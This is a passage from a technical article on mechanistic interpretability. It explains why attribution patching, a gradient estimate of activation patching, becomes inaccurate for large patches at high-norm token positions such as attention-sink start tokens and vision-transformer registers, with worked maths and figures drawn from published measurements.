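# Why gradient-based attribution fails for large patches at high-norm token positions

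## Activation patching, its gradient estimate, and tokens with very large activations

Attribution patching is a fast way to estimate how much one internal part of a neural network matters to the network's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of trained networks to explain what they compute, use it in place of activation patching, which is exact but slower. Attribution patching uses a gradient, which describes how the output responds to very small changes, but researchers often apply it to larger ones. The estimate may then be inaccurate, which is most concerning at a handful of tokens, in both language and vision models, whose internal vectors are far longer than those of their neighbours.

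### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens: word pieces for text, small square patches for an image, plus a few special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a sequence. Each token occupies one position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries. Each slot in the list is a channel. The model then works through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between positions, a small feed-forward network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, and both add their results to the vector already there. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as

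hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer and Fₗ is everything that layer l computes from it. Layers only ever add to this running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and the output of any one head is a small term in the sum.

The norm of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Squaring gives large entries disproportionate weight. As a made-up example, a vector with 10,000 entries of size 1 has a norm of 100. Changing one entry to 1,000 raises the norm to about 1,005, nearly all of it due to that entry.

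### Swapping one activation

The standard example comes from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the 2023 write-up that introduced the fast method. It uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John". Before the model picks a next token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The metric, M, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

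The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt up to one chosen layer.
3. At one chosen position, overwrite the vector with the saved clean one and let the remaining layers run as normal.
4. Read off M and compare it with its value in the untouched corrupted run.

If M shifts towards "Mary", the swapped vector was enough to convey who gave the bag. Repeating this for every layer and position maps the effect across the model. In GPT-2 Small, the early layers hold the information at the word that differs between the prompts, and around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the last token. Patches at words before the differing one have no effect, because the model reads from left to right and those words have identical vectors in both runs.

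Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels whatever raises both equally, such as the model's general prediction that a name comes next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this logit difference partly because it also detects components that make the right answer less likely.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can give different results. Suppose a behaviour needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, while breaking A alone in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, while breaking A alone has no effect. Instead of using an activation from another prompt, zero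 ablation replaces the original activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset.

### Gradient times difference

Write a for the activation in the run that receives the patch and a′ for its replacement. The patch is the difference, δ = a′ − a, and the patch size is the norm of δ. Activation patching measures the exact effect,

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

with the rest of the input held fixed. Attribution patching replaces this with

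Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) has one entry per channel, which is the slope of M when only that channel moves by a tiny amount. The estimate is the sum, over all channels, of this slope times the amount the patch moves the channel. For two channels with slopes of 0.5 and −0.2 that move by 2 and 1, the estimate is (0.5 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) = 0.8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same definitions and judges the estimate against the exact effect.

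The formula assumes that the gradient at the expansion point a stays the same all the way to a′. If M curves between the two points, the estimate has an error that is roughly proportional to the square of the patch size when the patch is small. The direction of patching therefore matters here too, because reversing it changes only the sign of δ but moves the expansion point to the other run, where the gradient may be quite different.

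Work from 2016 and 2017 had already used similar first-order formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of the method. Nanda saw how much computation such a formula could save in interpretability.

Activation patching needs one forward pass, a full run from input to output, for every site tested. Attribution patching needs two forward passes to get a and a′, and one backward pass to get the gradient at every site at once. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes as much as roughly four forward passes, however many sites there are. In his example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the compute of the gradient estimate.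 Patching single neurons would take far more passes, since Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

Images require many patching runs even when each patch covers the whole residual stream at one layer and position. A hypothetical but realistic model with 32 layers that divides an image into a 48 by 48 grid has 2,304 visual tokens and 73,728 combinations of layer and position. At half a second per forward pass, patching every combination would take a little over ten hours for one image and about six weeks for a hundred. The gradient estimate would take around two seconds per image.

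The comparison somewhat overstates the estimate's advantage, as Nanda admits, since a sensible experimenter would patch large blocks first and subdivide only the ones that matter. Kramár and colleagues combine the two methods by ranking all sites by the estimate and then running exact patches from the top of the list down. This catches sites with inflated estimates but does little for a site whose estimate is wrongly close to zero, because that site never comes near the top. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, make the related point that a large estimated effect does not imply a large error, and that checking every estimate requires as much computation as patching every site.

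### Massive activations, sinks and registers

A massive activation is a single value in the residual stream, in one channel at one position, that is far larger than nearly all the others. Sun and colleagues coined the term and offer a loose test: a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of the same hidden state (their name for the residual stream after a layer). These values are very rare and occur in the same few channels regardless of the input. In language models they appear at the first token and, depending on the model, also at full stops, line breaks or weak words such as "and" and "of". They emerge abruptly in an early layer and stay nearly constant until the last few. Sun and colleagues found that setting them to zero in two Llama 2 models made performance collapse, while setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. They conclude that the model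 uses these values as biases, constants it keeps in the residual stream because later layers depend on them.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Each position gathers information from other positions in proportion to weights that must add up to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines sinks by the mismatch between heavy attention and little content, and gives as examples the start token in language models and background patches in vision transformers. The name goes back to Xiao and colleagues, who wanted to run language models efficiently on very long streams of text. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, a model that kept only its most recent tokens in memory broke down as soon as the first few tokens of the text were dropped, and keeping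 four of those tokens fixed the problem. The common explanation, given in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), is that a position with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always visible. A competing explanation is that the model stores information at the sink for later use.

Sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens, and Sun and colleagues argue that the massive activations cause attention to concentrate there. But a long residual-stream vector at one token does not mean that attention copies a large vector from it to other positions. Attention computes keys and values from the residual stream, using the keys to decide where to look and the values as the content to copy. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's residual-stream vector is much longer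 than those of other tokens, while its keys and values are much shorter. In models that read both images and text, sinks also form on image patches that carry little information, according to *BOS Summary* (2026). Some of these sinks come from the vision encoder, which processes the image first, and others arise inside the language layers.

Register tokens come from vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that large, well-trained models turn a small share of image patches into high-norm tokens, mostly in plain background. These tokens hold less information than ordinary patches about their own pixels and location, and more about the whole image. The model seems to reuse uninformative patches as working memory. Darcet and colleagues therefore gave the model register tokens to use as memory instead, which have learned starting values and no image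 content. The model receives these extra tokens alongside the patches and discards them at the output. Models trained with registers stopped producing high-norm patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high-norm tokens to a sparse set of neurons, and added registers to trained models without retraining, by appending tokens and activating those neurons in them.

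Registers differ from high-norm patches in more than position. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that register features correspond to high-level visual concepts, while features of high-norm patches more often reflect structure and texture. Sun and colleagues doubt that registers act as working memory and think that registers, too, store fixed biases.

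The length of the vector matters for patching, regardless of which of these mechanisms produced it. A high-norm position is one whose residual-stream vector is far longer than those of most other positions in the same layer. Researchers choose the cutoff. Darcet and colleagues set theirs by hand after seeing that the norms fell into two clear groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2 percent in each model, so some positions are always labeled "outliers", even if none has an unusually large norm.

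### Small and big activations

Nanda compared his gradient estimate with exact patching on the John-and-Mary task. The estimate was decent for "small" activations, namely the outputs of heads, the vectors and attention patterns inside them, and most layer outputs. It was bad for "big" ones, chiefly the whole residual stream at a position, although it still showed roughly where the information was. It also failed for the first MLP layer. Nanda's explanation relied on layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters a layer, so a change counts as small only relative to the rest of the residual stream. He added that the first MLP layer appears to work as an extension of the model's token dictionary, and there is little reason to expect linear behaviour between two dictionary entries.

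This was one task on one small model, in a write-up that Nanda calls incomplete. The larger study by Kramár and colleagues does not establish how well the estimate works at high-norm positions. They tested it on heads and neurons, where patches are nearly always small relative to the full residual stream, and measured how well it ranked sites rather than how close it came to the true size of each effect. They were less sure about using it for whole layers and suggested ordinary activation patching there, unless a long input and many layers made that take too much compute. Patching every visual token at every layer does take too much compute, and this is also where the estimate has been tested least.

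"Big" also conflates the norm of a residual-stream vector, the size of the change when it is replaced, and the response of later layers, each of which applies its own normalisation and attention. Replacing a high-norm vector usually makes a large change, but a start token may have an enormous norm and hold the same vector in both runs, so patching between them has no effect to estimate. Zero-ablating that token makes the patch as long as the vector itself, yet the estimate would still be exact if M changed linearly along the patch. This leaves open whether the failures are caused by the size of the activation, the size of the change, or the shape of the network's response.

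## Why the error grows with the square of the patch, and where that stops

The error of the gradient estimate comes from changes in the metric's slope between the old activation and the new one. The error grows with the square of the patch size as long as the slope changes at a steady rate.

### Reducing the patch to one variable

An activation may have thousands of channels, but a single patch moves it along one straight line. Let t run from 0 (no patch) to 1 (the full patch), and define

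g(t) = M(a + tδ).

At t = 0.5, every channel has moved half its distance. The exact effect Δ is g(1) − g(0). Zhang and colleagues use a similar setup for many components at once, with a separate t for each, and isolate one component's effect by keeping all the other t's at zero.

By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ,

so g′(0) is the attribution patching estimate Δ̂. Differentiating again gives the curvature along the patch:

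g″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ.

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column per channel. Its entry for channels i and j is the rate at which the slope in channel i changes as channel j moves. δᵀHδ is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the distance the patch moves channel i and the distance it moves channel j.

The total change in g equals its average slope over the path. The error is therefore the average gap between the slope along the way and the slope at the start:

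E = Δ − Δ̂ = ∫₀¹ [g′(t) − g′(0)] dt.

Curvature at point t affects the slope over the rest of the path, which has length 1 − t. Early curvature therefore counts for more than late curvature, and the same error can be written as

E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g″(t) dt.

If the curvature kept its starting value throughout, this integral would equal ½g″(0), because 1 − t averages one half. Whatever the changing curvature adds to or takes from that value is the remainder, Φ. The full expansion is

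M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½δᵀHδ + Φ,

with H evaluated at a. The left side is the true effect. The first term on the right is the gradient estimate, and the other two together are its error.

### A bound on the remainder

The remainder depends on how far the Hessian drifts from its starting value. Zhang and Wang assume that the drift is at most proportional to the distance travelled. In symbols, there is a finite constant L₃ such that

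‖H(a + tδ) − H(a)‖ ≤ L₃t‖δ‖ for every t from 0 to 1.

The norm of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Lipschitz condition on the Hessian, with constant L₃, limits how fast the second derivatives can change. Zhang and Wang need this condition only on the line between the two activations, so L₃ may differ from one patch to the next.

The bound takes two steps. Multiplying the matrix by δ on both sides brings in two more factors of ‖δ‖, so at point t the curvature along the patch differs from its starting value by at most L₃t‖δ‖³. Weighting this by 1 − t and integrating gives

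|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = L₃‖δ‖³/6,

since the integral is ½ − ⅓ = 1/6.

Standard transformer parts are smooth enough for this. Zhang and Wang calculate that the third derivatives of GELU and SiLU, two activation functions common in MLPs, are at most about 0.78 and 0.31 in absolute value. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, is smooth everywhere, and normalisation layers are smooth as long as the quantity they divide by stays away from zero. These facts don't give a useful value of L₃ for a whole network, because curvature can compound from layer to layer. Zhang and Wang therefore make no claim about the whole network, though the bound held for most of the individual patches on which they estimated L₃.

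### Length and direction

If the patch doubles in length and keeps its direction, the gradient estimate doubles, the quadratic term quadruples, and the upper limit on the remainder rises eightfold. The absolute error therefore quadruples, provided the patch is short enough for the remainder to be negligible. The relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the estimate, only doubles because the estimate also doubles.

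How short is short enough depends on the curvature. Let c be the curvature per unit of length in the direction of the patch, so that the quadratic term is ½c‖δ‖². Comparing this with the bound shows that the quadratic term is sure to exceed the remainder as long as

‖δ‖ < 3|c|/L₃.

Beyond this length the quadratic term may still dominate, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The length depends on the site, the prompt and the direction of the patch, so no single patch size is safe throughout a model.

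The error also depends on the patch's direction, because M may curve sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. For example, suppose a metric over two channels is M(x, y) = x² + 5y, and the patch starts from (0, 0), where the gradient is (0, 5). A patch of (3, 0) has a true effect of 9 and an estimated effect of 0. A patch of (0, 3) has the same length, but its true and estimated effects are both 15, and the estimate stays exact however far y moves. Upward curvature in one channel can also cancel downward curvature in another, so a long patch can have almost no error.

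If a channel has a massive activation in one run and an ordinary value in the other, nearly all of the patch lies in that channel. Unless the curvature elsewhere is far greater, δᵀHδ is then roughly the square of that channel's change times the curvature of M in that channel. Even if the square is huge, the error is small when M is close to linear there.

Evidence on direction from real models is less clear. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that perturbations towards another real activation changed GPT-2 Small's output more than perturbations of equal length in random directions. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because follow-up work suggested that baseline effects might explain much of the difference.

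For a small patch, upward curvature makes the true effect greater than the estimate (E is positive), and downward curvature makes it smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. The expansion does not predict this, since each component has its own patch and curvature.

### When the response saturates

The logistic function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, is steepest at a = 0, and levels off at both ends. Suppose an activation has a single channel, the metric is M(a) = σ(a), and the expansion point is a = 1. The slope there is about 0.197 and the second derivative is about −0.091. The figures below come from this toy calculation, not from a model.

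| Patch | True effect | Gradient estimate | Error | Quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0192 | 0.0197 | −0.00046 | −0.00045 |
| 0.2 | 0.0375 | 0.0393 | −0.00186 | −0.00182 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.197 | −0.047 | −0.045 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.393 | −0.172 | −0.182 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 1.97 | −1.70 | −4.54 |
| 20 | 0.269 | 3.93 | −3.66 | −18.17 |

Doubling the patch from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the error by four, because the quadratic term accounts for nearly all of it, and the relative error rises from 2.3 to 4.7 percent. Doubling the patch from 10 to 20 multiplies the error by only about two. At these sizes the function is almost at its ceiling, so the true effect stays at 0.269 while the estimate keeps rising by 0.197 per unit, and the error grows linearly.

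Quadratic growth therefore holds only locally, and it must end if the slope of M is bounded. If the slope never exceeds G in size along the patch, it can differ from the starting slope by at most 2G, so the error cannot exceed 2G‖δ‖. For long patches, the error can therefore grow at most linearly with the size of the patch.

Past this point, the quadratic term no longer approximates the error well. At a patch of 10, it gives an error of −4.54, more than two and a half times the actual one. Adding it to the gradient estimate of 1.97 gives −2.58, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true effect than the gradient estimate alone. Adding the third-order term as well moves the estimate to about −8.5. For this function and starting point, the full series converges to the true effect only for patches shorter than about 3.3.

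The cubic bound still holds for the patch of 10 but has little practical use. The third derivative never exceeds 1/24 in magnitude over this range, so the bound allows a remainder of up to 6.9. The actual remainder is 2.8, and both figures are many times larger than the effect.

Zhang and Wang found a case in which the quadratic correction overshot. They tested Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on a name task like Nanda's. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, attribution patching had an average error of about 22 percent of the range of true effects, and adding the quadratic term raised it to 47 percent. Saturation would produce this pattern, but so would any response whose curvature changes enough along the patch. Normalisation is one likely cause of saturation in transformers.

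A patch of 10 is large in this example only because the slope of the logistic function changes substantially within a few units. If we stretch the function a hundredfold, so that M(a) = σ(a/100), and start from a = 100, a patch of 10 has the same error, −0.00046, that a patch of 0.1 had before. Whether a patch is large therefore depends on the distance over which the slope changes, and a patch with a norm in the hundreds may be small by that standard.

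*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives a rough idea of this distance for a single transformer layer. It replaced the layer's response with a linear approximation and added scaled copies of a reference vector to the layer's input. The approximation had an error of about 5 percent for perturbations of up to a tenth of that vector. A patch's effect usually passes through many layers before it reaches the output, so this figure does not apply directly to attribution patching. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) tested residual-stream patches in GPT-2-style models and also found that the response stayed close to linear only within a limited range of patch sizes.

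### When the response is flat at first

A response can also start out flat and change later. For the logistic function, a patch from a = −6 to a = 6 has a true effect of 0.995. The slope at −6 is so small that the gradient estimate is 0.03, and the quadratic term adds 0.18. If the patch runs from −15 to 15, the gradient estimate is about 0.00001 and the quadratic term about 0.0001, while the true effect is almost exactly 1. Patching in the opposite direction does not help, because the function is flat at both ends.

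Some language models respond in much this way. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual-stream vectors at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer, and moved in a straight line from one to the other in 50 evenly spaced steps. They patched in each intermediate vector and recorded the output. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". For this pair and two other dissimilar pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly.

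Janiak and colleagues mainly measured the distance between outputs, but the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the result is directly relevant to attribution patching. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, the jump became steeper as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as training went on. Untrained models responded almost linearly. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

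Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier rotated activations in GPT-2 Small in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They measured the change by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Some flatness is inevitable with this measure. KL divergence is zero before the perturbation and can never be negative, so its slope at the start must be zero. For the same reason, attribution patching would always estimate zero if its metric were the KL divergence from the unpatched output. But randomly generated vectors did not show the same plateau, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain it.

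*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found no plateaus around artificial activations, in this case combinations of features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active components. These experiments did find plateaus around real activations, which is where attribution patching takes its gradient.

The plateaus do not depend on normalisation. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) found almost identical curves in GPT-2 Large and a version of it without layer normalisation. The plateaus became flatter, and the jump sharper, with each further layer between the patch and the point of measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. These experiments followed a curved path between the two activations, so the results do not trace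 g(t) exactly.

A plateau at the expansion point can hide an important site, because the site's estimate comes out close to zero. Exact checks of the top-ranked sites therefore tend to catch saturation but miss plateaus. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components, which Zhang and Wang describe as a mismatch between the regions where the activation starts and ends, and a cancellation of effects. A jump between two plateaus is an example of such a mismatch.

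It is unclear how common plateaus are at high-norm positions. Janiak and colleagues, Heimersheim and Mendel, and *Activation Plateaus* all changed the last token of a text prompt, and none tested start tokens, registers or background patches of an image.

### Smoothness and patching one site at a time

The expansion requires M to have a well-defined second derivative along the patch. Networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative inputs with zero, do not always meet this condition. Suppose M is a single ReLU, the activation is −1 and the patch is 3. Every derivative at −1 is zero, so the expansion predicts no effect, but the true effect is 2. The error comes entirely from crossing the kink at zero. A patch shorter than 1 does not reach the kink and has no error.

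*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) analyses the same problem for small disturbances during training. It splits the error of a linear approximation into a smooth remainder and a part that arises only when units switch on or off.

Individual switches may not matter much in a large network. Gates are units that scale other units' signals up or down. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between one prompt's activation and the other's, while the output typically made only one large jump.

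The expansion also covers only one site at a time, with the input and all other patches held fixed. If two sites i and j change together, the quadratic part of the error contains an additional term,

δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ,

where Hᵢⱼ records how the slope at one site changes as the other moves. Suppose the metric is M = xy, with x and y at different sites and both initially zero. Changing either one to 3 has no effect, but changing both has an effect of 9. Attribution patching gives zero in all three cases, and so does the quadratic correction for each site alone.

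Nanda sees additivity as an advantage of the method, because the estimate for a whole layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. The exact effects don't necessarily add up this way. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez test linearity by comparing the effect of two patches together with the sum of their separate effects. They found that the difference grew once the patches left the near-linear range.

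An image with 2,304 visual tokens has about 2.65 million pairs of positions in one layer, and each pair has its own interaction term. So even if the error is small at each position alone, it can be large when a researcher replaces a whole region of the image.

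## How large the patch is at a high-norm position

A long activation does not always lead to a large patch. The patch size depends on the lengths of the old and new activations and on the angle θ between them:

‖δ‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖a′‖² − 2‖a‖‖a′‖ cos θ.

Two vectors of length 1,000 are identical if they point in the same direction. If they are 10 degrees apart, their difference has a length of about 174, and if they are at right angles, its length is about 1,414.

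The relative patch size is the patch size divided by the norm of the residual stream at the expansion point. A patch of length 100 has a relative size of 0.1 if the residual stream vector has length 1,000, and 2 if it has length 50. This ratio matters more than the patch size alone because later layers rescale each vector before they use it. The relative sizes below are estimates from published norms and simple geometry, not measurements of actual patches.

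### Measured norms

For language models, Sun and colleagues published the largest single values in the residual stream rather than norms, but the largest norms can be estimated from these values because a few channels account for nearly all of the length. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 text sequences. If both belong to the start token, its norm is about 2,970. The median magnitude in this model is 0.2, and a vector with 4,096 channels of that size would have a norm of 13. An ordinary token's norm is somewhat greater because some channels are larger, so the start token's vector is probably around a hundred times as long as an ordinary one.

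In Llama 2 13B, only the start token has massive activations. The two activations average −1,278 and −788, which gives a norm of about 1,500. The largest single value is 7,100 in Mixtral 8x7B and more than 15,000 in Llama 2 70B.

The contrast is smaller in vision transformers. Darcet and colleagues found that outlier tokens at the output of DINOv2 ViT-g, the largest version of a vision model from Meta, had norms roughly ten times those of other tokens. Most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, while 2.37 percent exceeded 150. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* also used 150 as the cutoff for outliers in the smaller DINOv2 ViT-L, and used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained to match images with captions.

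Some vision transformers have no high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found none in the original DINO, and found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, after about a third of training. Sun and colleagues studied a ViT-L trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. They found one channel with large values at every token, which does not make any position stand out.

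*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* examined LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a multimodal model that passes the output of a CLIP vision encoder to a Llama 3 language model. A few image patches had unusually high norms in the encoder's output, and the language model attended heavily to them when it answered questions about the image. The paper presents these norms as maps rather than numbers, so relative patch size can't be calculated from them.

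The norm of a high-norm token also depends on how the model is trained. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained several 7-billion-parameter language models, changing one setting at a time. The largest activation in the standard version was 3,818. Removing weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, raised it to 12,275, although the model predicted text slightly worse. Extra normalisation at the output of each block lowered it to 520 and slightly improved prediction.

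That last model had about as many attention sinks as the standard one. Another version, which replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each channel separately, had more sinks than the standard model even though its largest activation was only 153. Researchers therefore have to measure norms to find high-norm positions, because a position can be an attention sink and still have an ordinary norm.

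### Where the large values appear and fade

In the language models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, one or two early blocks add the large values to the residual stream, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The table converts their block numbers to layers. Its vision rows come from Darcet and colleagues for DINOv2 ViT-g and from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* for the other two models, whose layers are numbered from zero.

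| Model | Number of layers | Large values appear | Large values fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 12 | Layer 6 | Still present at the output |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 24 | Layer 17 | Last layer |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 40 | Around layer 15 | Still present at the output |

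Larger Llama models follow the same pattern. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced the large values to layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. A start token is therefore a high-norm position in nearly every layer of these language models, while an image patch becomes one only about a third of the way through the network or later.

The process can take several layers in vision models. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP ViT-L/14, which typically has two or three massive tokens among the 256 patches of an image. In layers 9 and 10, these tokens mostly attended to themselves and to the class token, which summarises the image. By layers 11 to 13, they drew a large share of attention from all other tokens.

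Last-layer norms can be misleading. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the maximum norm drops so much at the last layer that *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* used the second-to-last layer to identify outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* measures norms at the model's output, just before the final normalisation. For patching, the relevant norm is that of the layer that receives the patch.

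### Relative patch sizes in four situations

The relative size of a patch at a high-norm position depends on whether the vector is long in both runs or only one, whether the replacement is artificial, and whether the patch changes the whole vector or only one component's contribution.

| Patch | Example | Relative patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Long vector in both runs | Start token in Llama 2 7B | About 0.08 |
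| Long vector replaces an ordinary one | Image patch in DINOv2 ViT-g | About 9 to 11 |
| Ordinary vector replaces a long one | Image patch in DINOv2 ViT-g | About 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Zeros replace the vector | Any position | Exactly 1 |
| The position's own mean replaces the vector | Start token in Llama 2 7B | About 0.06 |
| One attention head's output changes | Start token in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B | Usually below 0.01 |

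### A long vector in both runs

In a language model, the patch at the first position is zero when two prompts begin with the same token, and it is usually small even when they begin with different tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models, and in each model more than 98 percent of the tokens developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes different tokens towards a shared direction, which an early MLP then amplifies.

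In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of high-norm tokens pointed in different directions before the MLP that creates the massive activations and were almost parallel after it. The large channels keep nearly fixed ratios to each other, and normalisation shrinks all the other channels towards zero. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same input from every such token.

The measurements from Sun and colleagues' 2024 study show how much the vectors still vary. In Llama 2 7B, the standard deviations of the two largest values were 141 and 83. For two unrelated sequences, the typical difference in these two channels is

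√(2 × (141² + 83²)) ≈ 231.

If the other channels each have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is typical of the ordinary channels in the same study, they raise the difference only to about 236, or 8 percent of the vector's norm. In Llama 2 13B, the two large channels had standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0, so they contribute a difference of only 24. The ordinary channels contribute more here. With a standard deviation of 0.7 each, they bring the total to about 75, or 5 percent of the norm.

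A difference of 236 is less than a tenth of the length of the start token's vector, but many times the length of an ordinary token's vector. Judged by size alone, this patch would rank among the largest in the model.

The vector may differ between inputs mostly in length, with little change in direction. In Llama 2 7B, both large channels have a standard deviation of about 5.5 percent of their mean, which fits the fixed ratios that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found.

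Two high-norm vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ greatly in length. The four largest activations that Sun and colleagues listed for Llama 2 7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first is about 1.7 times the second, and the third is about 1.7 times the fourth, which suggests that each pair comes from one token and that the two tokens' vectors are almost parallel. If so, the vectors are about 3,040 and 930 long, and replacing one with the other would be a patch of about 2,110. The patch's relative size would be 0.7 if the longer vector was the expansion point and 2.3 if the shorter one was.

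Register tokens can also have high norms in both runs. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in the third of the four registers. Its position is the same for every image, unlike the positions of high-norm patches in models without registers. When the researchers replaced every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of the model. The registers' variation between images therefore had little effect on classification.

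The registers still contain information about the image. Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify types of aircraft from a single token. It was right 71.1 percent of the time with a register and 14.5 percent with an ordinary image-patch token. This does not contradict the replacement experiment, because a token can contain information that the model does not need for its output. But a patch between two registers may be small relative to their length and still contain the information that interests the researcher.

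In vision transformers, this patch is almost never exactly zero. Every token can attend to every other token, so a change anywhere in the image can slightly alter the register.

### A long vector in one run only

Without registers, the high-norm positions vary from image to image. Darcet and colleagues found them more often near the border than in the centre. Photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so the border tends to contain more of the plain background where these tokens form.

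Suppose that 2.37 percent of tokens are high-norm, as in DINOv2 ViT-g, and that they are equally likely to occur anywhere. For two unrelated images, the chance that a given position is high-norm in exactly one is

2 × 0.0237 × 0.9763 ≈ 4.6 percent.

The chance that a given position is high-norm in both images is about 0.06 percent. In a 48 by 48 grid, around 107 positions would be high-norm in one image but not the other, and one or two would be high-norm in both.

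The assumption that all positions are equally likely to be high-norm is not quite right, since Darcet and colleagues found some that were high-norm in more than 20 percent of images. But even at a position with a 20 percent chance, the vector would be long in exactly one of two unrelated images 32 percent of the time, and in both only 4 percent.

Suppose an ordinary vector has a norm of 50 and an outlier has a norm of 500, in line with the roughly tenfold difference that Darcet and colleagues reported. The patch between them then has a norm between 450 and 550, whatever the angle between the vectors. Relative to the norm of the expansion point, the patch's size is between 9 and 11 if that point is the ordinary vector, and between 0.9 and 1.1 if it is the outlier. Reversing the direction of patching can therefore change the relative size by a factor of ten without changing the length of the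 patch.

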